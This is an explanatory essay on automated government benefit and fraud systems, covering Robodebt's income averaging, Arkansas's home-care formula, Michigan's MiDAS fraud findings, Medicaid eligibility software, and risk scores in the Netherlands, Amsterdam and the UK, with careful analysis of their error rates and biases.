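HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. Marks reports that nearly half of the 650 closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The 39% includes people whom the PAYE check clears before an enquiry begins, and the new figure excludes them. Without them, the rate in the first rollout was also about half, so the higher figure doesn't show that HMRC has become better at choosing whom to investigate. The 650 cases are also an early sample, and the rate could change considerably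 as slower cases close, as it did in the first rollout.

### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's unemployment and student benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office mainly needs to know how much they earn each year. In 2015 the Australian government began using the tax office's annual figures to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme later known as Robodebt.

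The government had compared tax and benefit records for years. When the records disagreed, staff would often ask the employer for payroll details to see what the person had earned and when. Under Robodebt, claimants had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't provide fortnightly figures, the software divided their income evenly over the period of employment on the tax record, which could be the whole year even if they had worked for only part of it. It then recalculated their benefits as if they had earned that average every fortnight.

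An invented example shows how this could create a debt that a claimant doesn't owe. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and each dollar a claimant earns above $100 a fortnight reduces the payment by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then has no work for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully, and correctly receives $500 each time.

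| | Actual figures, second half of the year | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Dividing the woman's annual income of $26,000 by 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would fall by $450 (half of $900) to $50. The software would calculate that she had been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights. She would get a bill for $5,850 even though the tax record, her reports to the benefits agency and the arithmetic were all correct.

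Averaging does little harm if someone earns about the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total for someone whose pay varies, if they claim all year and every extra dollar reduces their benefit at the same rate. But people tend to claim when they are earning less than usual. Their average income over the year is then higher than their income while on benefits, so the mistakes mostly produce debts that people don't owe.

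Staff could have caught this by looking at payslips or bank statements, or by asking the employer when the person had worked. Deanna Amato, who challenged the government in court, had a supposed debt of more than A$2,500. When officials recalculated the debt from her actual fortnightly pay, she owed less than A$2.

In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared that her debt was not valid. The law required proof of what she had earned in particular fortnights, which an average could not provide. The government ended the scheme in 2020 and began refunding the money. When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been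 overpaid, but averaging couldn't show who they were or how much they owed.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to the Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

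The government could have stopped the scheme when a tribunal that hears benefits appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Instead, it generally accepted each result for the individual without appealing, so no higher court considered the question and the software kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission found that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it brought in.

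The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds. The victims later tried to reopen it, using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would bring the compensation to A$587 million, an average of about A$1,350 for each of the 433,000 people.

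### The Arkansas home-care formula

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help older and disabled people wash, dress and eat, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help to approve. The state then used a formula instead. Officials argued that this would be more consistent, which was a reasonable aim because two nurses could approve different hours for people with the same needs.

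The formula came from a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which researchers developed for nursing homes. They measured how much staff time residents used and grouped residents whose care cost about the same. A version for home care followed. Systems like this are useful for dividing a budget, because a home with many high-cost residents should get more money than one with few. If the formula overestimates the cost of some residents and underestimates the cost of others, the errors partly cancel out across the whole home, but nothing offsets the error when a person living alone gets too few hours of care.

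The groups are also fairly broad, so two people in the same group could use very different amounts of help. When Poss and colleagues tested the home-care version on Canadian data in 2008, it explained only around a third of the variation in the cost of people's care, including unpaid care from relatives. Because the researchers had measured the care people received, the formula couldn't show whether that care was enough.

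In Arkansas a nurse still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but the software used only some of the answers, and the nurse could no longer adjust the result. The software first checked for particular conditions and treatments, such as a serious pressure sore or tube feeding. It then checked how much help the person needed to eat, use the toilet, move in bed and get from a bed to a chair. It used this information to put each person in one of 23 groups, and the state assigned a number of hours to each group.

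This is why a small change in the answers could reduce someone's care by many hours. In an invented example, people who score 11 or more for physical needs get 35 hours a week and those who score 10 get 25. If a nurse records that someone needs a little less help with eating, and their score falls from 11 to 10, they lose ten hours a week, although a carer might save only a few minutes at each meal. Another person's score could fall from 15 to 11 without any effect on their hours. Many of the questions also asked only about the previous three days, so the result could depend on whether the nurse came during a good week.

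Some people gained hours under the formula, but thousands lost them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed and using the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Dobbs's condition had not improved. When people like Dobbs asked for an explanation, the nurses could say only that the computer had made the decision.

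Litigation brought by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software didn't even apply the formula correctly. The software's supplier had used a version that did not account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy mistake affected hundreds of people, most of whom got fewer hours than the formula should have given them. Staff who understood the formula could have found both errors by working out a few cases by hand, including people with each condition, and comparing the answers with the software's, but Arkansas had no such staff. Correcting the code would not have solved the larger problem, so staff would also have had to visit some of the people whose hours had fallen to find out whether they could manage.

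The courts ruled against Arkansas on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the formula measured need well. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's letters didn't properly explain the cuts. In a separate case, a state judge temporarily blocked the use of the formula for the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the state judge invalidated the whole policy because officials had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. Arkansas replaced the system in 2019 with an assessment that bases the hours on the tasks a person needs help with and the time each one takes.

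## Automatic findings of fraud and ineligibility

Robodebt billed many people for debts they didn't owe. Michigan's unemployment software also recorded that people had lied to get benefits. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, links the project to the 2008 recession, which left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and to an audit suggesting the agency had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from first suspicion to seizing wages without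 anyone looking at it.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

MiDAS combined data matching with a rule engine. In its 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and sent a questionnaire when the two were inconsistent.

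Some of the mismatches came from averaging, as in Robodebt. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. According to a lawsuit that Undark describes, the agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused Grifka of earning $723.62 in each, including the weeks without work. Other cases began with a disagreement about why a job had ended. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, which would rule out benefits, but Colvin understood that the company had suspended her and then let her go. A lawyer for Colvin told Undark that the software automatically took the employer's side. At a hearing in 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

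Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online, or 14 days on paper. It asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but it didn't explain why the agency suspected them or warn them that the agency would treat silence as fraud. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said any mistake was unintentional.

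Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not assess it. A missing reply was poor evidence of intent, because many people never saw the questions. According to an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. Sometimes it failed to send the questionnaire at all.

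The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. In an example from Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, someone who had received $10,000 would be billed $50,000 before interest. Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of repaying $7,095 in benefits. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and if they didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

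Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only when the state took $11,000 from a tax refund. He phoned the agency repeatedly before he reached someone, who told him the deadline for appealing had passed. Undark reports that the state's auditor found that about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency's phone line in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. A sudden rise in fraud findings could therefore look like a success to officials who didn't check whether the findings were correct.

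### Where the 92%, 93% and 85% come from

The three best-known error rates for MiDAS come from different sets of cases. The 92% rate comes from an audit by the Michigan Auditor General and covers only fraud findings that people appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld 8% of these findings. Not all of the other 92% were mistakes. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program* reports that judges reversed or dismissed 64% of the appealed findings and sent 22% back to the agency for another look. They presumably changed the decision in the remaining 6%.

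Appeals are a selected sample, and only 4,955 of the roughly 68,000 fraud findings from this period, or 7%, ended in an appeal decision. Judges sided with the agency in 21% of appeals unrelated to fraud, so fraud findings alone don't explain its poor record at hearings.

The 93% figure comes from the agency. FOX 17 reported in December 2016 that the agency had finished reviewing 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number overturned at 20,965 and notes that the US Department of Labor took part. Some later accounts, including a summary of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), attribute the figure to the auditor. But the Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists the MiDAS audit as published in February 2016, ten months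 before the agency announced its result. The auditor's and agency's figures are almost the same, which probably explains the confusion.

The agency later extended its review to every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from SBAM, the state's small business association, adds the combined total.

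| Fraud findings | Who checked them | Number checked | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | Judges | Appeals covered by the audit | 92% not upheld, 64% reversed or dismissed |
| Decided by computer, first batch | The agency | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, full review | The agency | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to staff | The agency | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, both kinds | The agency | 62,784 | 70% |

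For decisions that MiDAS made alone, 85% is the best figure for the error rate because it covers the most cases. If the 40,195 cases include the whole first batch, the agency overturned about 74% of the rest. The first batch was therefore worse than average, and its error rate should not be applied to everyone. Kohl applies that rate, 93%, to over 60,000 findings, which would mean at least 55,800 were wrong, but the agency overturned 43,928.

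### What the agency meant by a wrong finding

The agency says that in most of the fraud findings it reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. They no longer faced the penalty, but could still have to repay the benefits.

This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in which staff had taken part. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter. As in Robodebt, such an average can't establish an overpayment, let alone fraud. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so the review may have benefited some people who had been working while claiming. The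 85% is best understood as the share of automatic findings that the agency could not support. That is still a serious failure, because each finding came with a penalty.

### Why staff involvement did not fix the findings

The agency overturned 44% of the findings in cases that MiDAS had referred to staff, about half the rate for automatic findings. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the lower rate is not proof that staff prevented half of the mistakes.

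Staff also applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that a missing reply meant fraud. A caseworker who followed that rule would reach the same wrong conclusion as MiDAS. In 15% of the 6,872 reversals, reviewers learned something new by contacting the claimant, and the original staff might have learned it the same way.

It wasn't clear which cases staff had decided. An agency witness told the federal court that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the computer's log showed automatic changes within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's totals also changed. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement. By August it counted 22,589, and its count of cases decided by computer had roughly doubled.

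Before the launch, the consulting firm CSG recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions, which an examiner would then review. This would have been safer than what the agency did, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it was too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have protected people whose only mistake was filling out a form badly.

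### Settlements and court rulings

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but it kept collecting money on the old ones. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting until staff had reviewed and confirmed each case (Associated Press, 2017). The state had agreed to the order, and later that year it settled the case and promised not to use the automated system without human review. Michigan also passed laws that cut the maximum penalty to the amount of the overpayment and ban fraud findings based only on a computer-detected mismatch.

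A second federal case, Cahoo's, was less successful. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. The trial judge later found that MiDAS's forms did not adequately tell people that they were accused of fraud. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the last two agency supervisors in the case were immune from the claim. The four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them, the state had sent notices before it took any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly made such a procedure illegal. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

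A class action in the state courts brought the largest payout. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and in January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, or about $6,700 each before legal costs. Separately from the settlement, the agency had reviewed the cases of nearly 50,000 people and promised $20.8 million in refunds. But Kohl writes that it was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline.

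Michigan has hired the consulting company Deloitte to replace MiDAS. Deloitte already dominates the market for software that decides who can get Medicaid, with contracts in 25 states worth at least $6 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid*.

### How Medicaid software misses a route to coverage

People can qualify for Medicaid in many ways, such as through pregnancy, disability or low income, each with its own conditions. Federal rules require a state to consider all of these ways before it ends someone's coverage, and a person who qualifies in any one of them keeps Medicaid.

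Software that leaves out one eligibility test can look very accurate. Suppose a state reviews the coverage of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom qualify only through a disability route that the software doesn't check. If the software handles everyone else correctly, it makes the right decision 99% of the time, but it ends coverage for all 1,000 of those people.

Some routes to Medicaid are hard to check because they depend on a person's past. People who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and older people with little money, can usually get Medicaid too. A rise in their Social Security pension can push them over the income limit for SSI, but federal law lets many of them keep Medicaid as if the rise hadn't happened. Software will wrongly reject them if it checks only their current income, and not whether they used to receive SSI and why it stopped. Upturn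 (2024), a non-profit that studies technology and inequality, lists mistakes about past SSI among the failures of Deloitte-run systems and reports such problems in Tennessee and Michigan.

Upturn also describes systems that failed to recognise documents people had uploaded, and so ended their coverage for not returning them. The eligibility rules could be correct in this case, because the error is in the information they are applied to.

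All of these failures can happen without machine learning. The agency wrote the MiDAS rule that people who ignore a questionnaire are frauds, and the software applied it thousands of times. A Medicaid system can reject disabled people without having learned a bias against them, if a programmer has left out the test they would pass.

Because rule engines are consistent, their mistakes should be easier to find than those of a learned risk score. Whenever a state changes the software, it can run a test case for each route to Medicaid and check the results. When one person's complaint reveals a missing eligibility check, the state can search for everyone else in the same position. However, KFF Health News found that changes to Deloitte-run systems often add costs far above the original contracts, which can delay corrections while people go without care.

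### The Tennessee ruling

Tennessee launched a Deloitte-built eligibility system in 2019. DiJuana Davis and her children lost their Medicaid coverage that year, and Davis joined other recipients in suing the state. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for millions in America* (2024) reports that a Tennessee Medicaid official blamed many of the problems on "some unforeseen flaws or gaps" and "some design errors" in a court filing. Davis's coverage had ended because both the state and Deloitte made mistakes when moving records into the new system.

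In August 2024 federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that Tennessee had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Among other failings, the system did not consider every route to eligibility before ending coverage. Crenshaw wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law entitles them to. The plaintiffs had not sued Deloitte, so the ruling concerned the state's duties. A state remains responsible for giving people the coverage they qualify for, even when it pays a company to write the software.

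### Disabled people in Michigan and the new Medicaid rules

Similar problems continued in Michigan after the Tennessee ruling. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, describe Marie Noon, who takes eight medications a day for a rare inflammatory disease and its effects. One of them prevents a dangerously fast heart rate. Michigan denied her Medicaid in 2025 because of an error in the state's Deloitte-run system, and she paid hundreds of dollars for medication. The NPR version of the investigation, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026), adds that Michigan reversed the decision only after months of pushback. Noon is a former bank manager who is comfortable with computers, but she still wanted to give up several times. Others in her position may well have given up, and their cases would look like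 correct denials in the state's records.

Pradhan and colleagues also report that the 2025 federal law is inundating these systems with required changes. From January 2027, states must check that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or are exempt. The rules apply mainly to adults who qualify because of low income under the Medicaid expansion, which most states have adopted. States must also renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of once a year. Michigan has expanded Medicaid, while Tennessee and Florida have not, so the changes will affect their systems very differently.

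People who get Medicaid because of a disability don't have to meet the work requirement. But if the software misses the disability route and treats someone as an ordinary low-income adult, that person may have to prove 80 hours of work or claim a separate exemption for ill health. The software can miss exemptions in the same way, because it has to check all of them before it can correctly conclude that someone has none. Payroll records can confirm that a person has a job, but they won't show that someone is too ill to work or is caring for a disabled relative.

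More frequent renewals cause more mistakes even if the software's error rate stays the same. If a state renews 500,000 adults once a year and wrongly ends coverage for 1% of them, 5,000 people lose it. With two renewals a year, the total is about 10,000, and staff have twice as many mistakes to correct.

Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that over 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. These people could still lose coverage if the state had no record of their work or exemption.

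## Risk scores and AI case reviews that choose whom to check

MiDAS and the Medicaid systems applied written rules to every case. A risk score only picks out cases for staff to check, and a person still decides whether anything is wrong.

### How an agency builds a risk score

An agency starts with old cases that staff have checked, and labels each one correct or incorrect. It then chooses features, facts about a case that might help tell the two apart. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, built a model like this in 2013. Its features included the family's income, the number of children, the type of childcare and the distance from home to the provider, according to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

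Next, in training, a program works out how strongly each feature is associated with incorrect cases. If claims with a provider more than 10 kilometres away were wrong more often than others, the program raises the score of every new claim with a provider that far away, and the bigger the difference, the more it raises the score. Features that were common among correct claims lower the score. The Dutch model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

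The agency then has to use the scores to decide which claims its staff will check. It can set a threshold and check every claim above it, or start with the highest score and continue until the staff run out of time. The Dutch tax authority started with the highest score, once a month. When few staff were free, they checked only the claims with the very highest scores, so a family's chance of a check depended partly on how busy the office was.

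### How biased checks become biased labels

The program learns from the labels what an incorrect claim looks like, so it also learns any bias in the labels. Suppose a city has 1,000 claims in the north and 1,000 in the south, and 100 are wrong in each. Officials distrust the north, so they check 500 claims there and only 100 in the south, choosing at random within each area. They find 50 errors in the north and 10 in the south. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 5% in the north and 1% in the south. The program will treat northern claims as five times as risky as southern ones, although the true error rate is 10% in both areas.

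The agency can avoid this by training the program only on checked claims, because 10% of those were wrong in each area, but this works only if staff judged claims from both areas the same way. Suppose half of the errors are missing signatures, and staff phone southern families to get the form signed but mark northern families' claims as incorrect. The labels would then give error rates of 10% in the north and 5% in the south.

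The opposite bias is also possible. If staff opened southern files only when something looked badly wrong, the checked southern claims would contain more errors than the checked northern ones, and the program would overestimate the risk in the south.

Once the agency starts using the score to choose which claims to check, most new labels come from high-scoring claims. The Dutch tax authority retrained its model partly on claims the model had selected, but it also added some picked at random. Random checks provide labels for low-scoring claims, but they don't correct labels from staff who are stricter with some families than with others.

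### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost of childcare for the poorest working families. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to pay some of it back. From 2011 the government treated suspected fraud increasingly harshly. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021).

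The tax authority used the risk model from April 2013 to November 2019. The model gave applicants a higher score if they did not have Dutch citizenship. The Ministerie van Financiën says citizenship was included because there had recently been a fraud case involving Bulgarians, and because staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. Those difficulties were a reason to offer the applicants help, but the model put them in the same queue as people suspected of cheating.

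The feature mattered less over time, as the model received more examples of correct claims from people who weren't Dutch citizens. The tax authority dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

Staff who checked the selected claims saw neither the risk score nor the reason for the selection. Not seeing the score should have made automation bias less likely, because they had nothing to defer to. But without the reason, they had no specific problem to look for and couldn't tell parents why they were under suspicion. When staff thought something was wrong, they asked for documents. If a parent didn't send them, or the tax authority didn't record them properly, the authority could wrongly reduce the benefit.

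Amnesty International writes that selection led immediately to the suspension of payments. According to the ministry, new applicants could wait one to several months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

### How much of the harm came from the score

The worst financial harm came after a check, when the tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the childcare cost. For example, a hypothetical family that received €12,000 and paid its childcare provider €100 too little could owe the full €12,000. Poorer families received more benefit, so they had more to repay.

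Another rule made the debts harder to pay. If a parent owed more than a set amount, which Amnesty International gives as €3,000, the tax authority automatically recorded, without using a risk score, that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It then refused them a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and they had to repay everything within 24 months. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, reports that 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label between 2012 and 2019. A later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were unjustified.

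The institute also compared how often the tax authority selected parents of Dutch and foreign origin for checks. It counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign or second nationality or had migrated recently. These are the figures for 2014, when about 528,000 people received the benefit:

| Type of check | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 |
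| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.2 |
| Rule that selected large claims | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 |
| Fraud teams | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 |
| Any of these | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 |

NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) correctly reported the model's eightfold difference. But the model selected fewer than 3% of parents of foreign origin, and ordinary checks reached six times as many of them. The most unequal method was the fraud teams' investigations of suspect childcare organisations and childminding agencies. Officials also searched their databases by nationality. Amnesty International describes how an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

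These differences alone do not show how often the checks were mistaken. The gaps remained when the institute compared parents of the same sex, or with the same number of children or type of childcare. It did not compare parents with the same income, and income could explain part of the gap because poorer families make larger claims. Still, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the tax authority has to prove otherwise in individual cases.

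The model made parents of foreign origin much more likely to face a check, and the repayment rules could turn a check into financial ruin. The rules probably did more of the damage, because they applied however the tax authority had found the family. Even without the model, the fraud teams and the repayment rules would have harmed thousands. If the authority had reclaimed only the amount of each mistake, few families would have lost their homes, although the model would still have been discriminatory.

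The government had received more than 69,000 applications for compensation and assessed them all by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents it recognised as victims had received an average of €40,400. Dutch agencies still use profiling to look for fraud, and in May 2026 a commission urged them to stop because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

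### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate, a choice caseworkers normally made. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the investigations, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It also gave its code and documents to journalists, whose analysis appears in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

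Smart Check used 15 features and a type of model that shows staff how much each feature adds to the score. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, lists information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The features did not include gender or ethnicity, though the designers knew that other features could be related to them.

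The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias. An investigation could still be unpleasant, because investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home.

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports used the city's results to compare Dutch citizens with other applicants in four ways:

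| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and Dutch citizens on the other, the share of flags that were wrong. These results are compatible because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Biased labels may explain some of that difference, since the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective.

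When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't be equally accurate for both groups in every sense. Suppose a model catches 60% of the applications worth investigating in each group and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Its precision would be 75% in a group with a base rate of 60%, but only 64% in a group with a base rate of 47%. Equalising precision would make one of the other rates unequal.

Amsterdam therefore had to choose a measure, and it chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases, wrongly selecting women more often than men and Dutch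 citizens slightly more often than others.

The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest among applications worth investigating, and did the opposite among the others. This weakened the link between nationality and the labels, so the model was less likely to raise the scores of people whose other features resembled those of non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups differed more than before in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and people without children also grew.

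### The live pilot and why the city stopped

Amsterdam piloted the corrected model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men.

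The model also did no better than the caseworkers. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed. In November 2023 the Municipality of Amsterdam announced that it was shelving the project. It still says in its register entry, last changed in September 2025, that the model can choose applications better than staff can.

The training data probably explain the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the data were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A program trained on data with so many problem cases will overestimate how many there are among new applicants, and the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

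The reversed bias is harder to explain. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data, or the correction may have gone too far. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group. The city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model replaced their selection during the pilot. If both had assessed every application, the city would have learned more about which was fairer.

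Amsterdam's failure shows that removing a bias from old data doesn't guarantee fair results with new applicants, though it doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible. The city discovered the unfair results because it kept measuring after the launch, and it stopped before many people had gone through the system.

### The UK housing benefit model

A risk score can work without machine learning. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) chooses housing benefit claims for review with a tool that weighs characteristics such as the claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. Council staff contact the claimants it flags and ask for evidence. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that in a pilot, 64% of the flagged claimants were receiving the wrong amount. Once the tool was in use, the share was 37% in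 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23.

About two thirds of the flags therefore led to no change. But this is a share of reviewed high-risk claims, not of everyone on housing benefit, and the reviews looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, refers to hundreds of thousands of innocent people every year. But the Guardian's figure of just over 200,000 covers three years, or about 70,000 a year.

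The fall from 64% to about 36% is a more serious problem for the DWP than the two-thirds figure, because the department used the pilot to justify adopting the tool. If the pilot included only the claims with the highest scores, precision would fall when councils began to review claims with lower scores. The kinds of people claiming housing benefit may also have changed.

The tool may still be worthwhile. The reviews saved £2.71 for every £1 they cost in 2021-22. About £4.4 million went on checks that found nothing, or around £22 per check, though this presumably leaves out the time claimants spent finding documents. An inquiry by the UK information commissioner into 11 councils found no evidence that such tools had harmed claimants. A request for evidence is much less harmful than a suspended payment, and by January 2024 the DWP had stopped routinely suspending claims for universal credit,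 the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, when a separate AI tool flagged them.

To judge the tool, the DWP would also need to know how often councils would find errors if they chose claims at random. If 15% of all claims were wrong, the tool would more than double the share of reviews that find an error. If 30% were wrong, it would barely help, and councils could choose at random instead, without treating anyone differently because of their age or gender.

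### AI reviews of food-assistance cases

American states are now buying similar tools for SNAP, mainly to avoid the new penalties for payment errors. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), runs on Google's Vertex AI and combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. Vertex AI supports both LLMs and more conventional machine learning, so one can't infer much from the platform about how MiCARA chooses what to flag.

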